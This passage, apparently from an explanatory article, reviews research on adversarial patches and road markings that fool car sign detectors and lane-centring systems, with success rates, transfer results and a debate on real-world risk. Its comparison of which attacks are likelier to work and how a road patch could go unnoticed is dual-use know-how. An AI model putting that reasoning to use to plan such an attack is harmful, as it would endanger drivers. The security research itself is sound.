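The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 tests and worked all three times in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign. FTE, which transferred between research models far better than the other attacks, fooled none of the cars, although its developers had reported success on an unnamed commercial vehicle.

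These results are good evidence that a patch computed on a research model rarely works on a different manufacturer's car, but weaker evidence about any single test. An attack that worked half the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. The repeats also used the same printed sign under almost the same conditions, so they add little information beyond the first run.

The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all cars sold by five brands, but the team tested only four models, each from a different brand. Models from the same brand can use different cameras and software, so the true share could be much smaller.

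### Cars that remember a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues propose that the cars' memory of signs is a major reason for the low success rate. To test for this memory, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, and cleared or updated it on their displays only as they passed that place. Object trackers usually delete an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it.

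With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed every time the car could read it. Suppose there are ten separate opportunities, and the attack works at each with probability p. The chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is

p¹⁰

which is 35% for p = 0.9 and about 0.1% for p = 0.5. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign has the opposite advantage, since one success is enough. The chance is then

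1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

or 65% for p = 0.1. By this stricter standard, some published hiding attacks with success rates of roughly 50 to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

Memory can't fully explain the results on the four cars. The attacks fooled only one car, which had this memory, and the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign. A simpler explanation is that the patches didn't affect the detectors in most of the cars, because those detectors differ from the two research models. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the detectors found in each image, which closed systems don't show.

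The low speed may also have helped the cars with a memory, because a single correct reading of the sign defeats the attack. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the slower approach gives it about five times as many images of the sign.

### What signs can and cannot show about lanes

Remembering earlier detections protects a car well against attacks that hide signs, because a stop sign doesn't move and the car needs to detect it only once. Memory helps less with lane centring, which has to keep measuring the lane as the road bends. One correct measurement during an attack would interrupt the false steering, but it wouldn't protect the car from the next false measurement. The older openpilot networks carried information from one image to the next, and the road patch still worked against them on recorded drives.

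Lane attacks also need less time to work than attacks that hide signs. About a second of consistent steering in one direction is enough, whereas a hiding attack must last for the whole approach to a sign, which takes several seconds at normal speeds. Drivers also have more time to notice a missed sign than to correct a car that is already leaving its lane. The low success rate for sign attacks therefore can't be used to estimate the success rate for road patches.

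The finding that attacks transfer poorly between models is more likely to hold on real roads. Patches computed on research models rarely worked on commercial sign detectors, and DERAIL's patterns hardly transferred between planners with different image encoders. An attacker who wants to fool a closed lane-centring system would probably need access to that system or a close copy. Jing and colleagues had such access when they designed their road markings for a Tesla.

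Both sign studies show that a network's error rate can be a poor guide to the car's behaviour, and this also applies to lanes. The rest of the driving system often compensated for errors in reading signs, whereas small lane errors can add up. The commercial-car study recorded only what appeared on the dashboard, so even its two successful attacks don't show what a car that brakes for stop signs would have done.

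### Changing software and a fatal crash without an attacker

openpilot is the clearest example of a system on public roads that outputs a path directly from camera images, but its network has changed greatly since the road-patch tests. Tesla's software has also changed in kind. In its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers in 2024, the company said that a single end-to-end network had replaced its earlier software for city streets. The experiments with stickers and road markings therefore can't show how that network would respond to the same road.

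Lane errors can be fatal even without an attack. In March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, steered into the paved area between diverging lanes and hit a barrier, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Autopilot's limitations caused the steering error. It also found that the driver did not react, probably because he was distracted by a phone game and relied too much on the system.

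The crash confirms that a production car can follow a false path, that its driver can fail to intervene, and that the result can be fatal, as attack researchers warn. Emergency braking may not help, since Sato and colleagues cite a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes. Neither the crash nor the study shows how easily an attacker could cause the initial steering error with a pattern on the road.

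### The dispute over practical risk

Some evidence suggests that published tests understate the danger. Researchers outside the companies usually can't inspect a commercial car's network, so they have to develop attacks on other models and rely on them transferring to the car. They also lack the test tracks needed for experiments at normal speeds. The sign tests, for example, took place at walking pace. A well-resourced attacker who reverse-engineered one popular car would have a large advantage over these researchers. Even without such access, two of the 30 sign tests succeeded every time. When Wang, Luo and colleagues designed an attack around the car's braking, it caused violations where the older attacks had caused none.

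A patch can also affect many cars, so even a low success rate could matter on a busy road. If 20,000 cars pass the patch in a day, 1% of them run the vulnerable software with lane centring switched on, and the patch works on one in 20 of those, it would mislead ten cars that day.

One argument that the practical risk is low is that the attack depends on conditions the attacker can't control. Sato and colleagues assume that the attacker has the same system as the victim, has filmed the target road with it and knows how the car responds to steering. They also assume that the victim drives at the speed limit with at least five to nine seconds of clear road ahead. At 65 mph, that is about 145 to 260 metres without another vehicle, which is rare in heavy traffic. Rain, low sun or a software update can also make the patch less effective, although patches computed for one version of openpilot often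 worked on others.

Attackers who only want to cause harm also have simpler options than a computed patch, which takes a lot of work and may fail. Someone willing to cover 36 metres of a highway lane could cause a crash by blocking it instead. Removing a stop sign endangers every driver at the junction, whatever car they are in.

That argument is convincing for indiscriminate sabotage but less so for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. Human drivers can see an obstacle and may avoid or report it, but they would probably take a dirty patch for a road repair. The patch would affect only cars that steer themselves, and after a crash it might look like an ordinary software failure. To find the cause, investigators would have to suspect the road surface and keep the car's camera images.

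Much of the disagreement is about whether attacks fail on commercial cars because the cars are robust or because the attackers don't know enough about them. Outside researchers can't easily tell which, but manufacturers can because they have the network's weights, the vehicles and closed test tracks. They could compute a patch for their own system, print it at full size and drive over it at normal speed with a safety driver on board.
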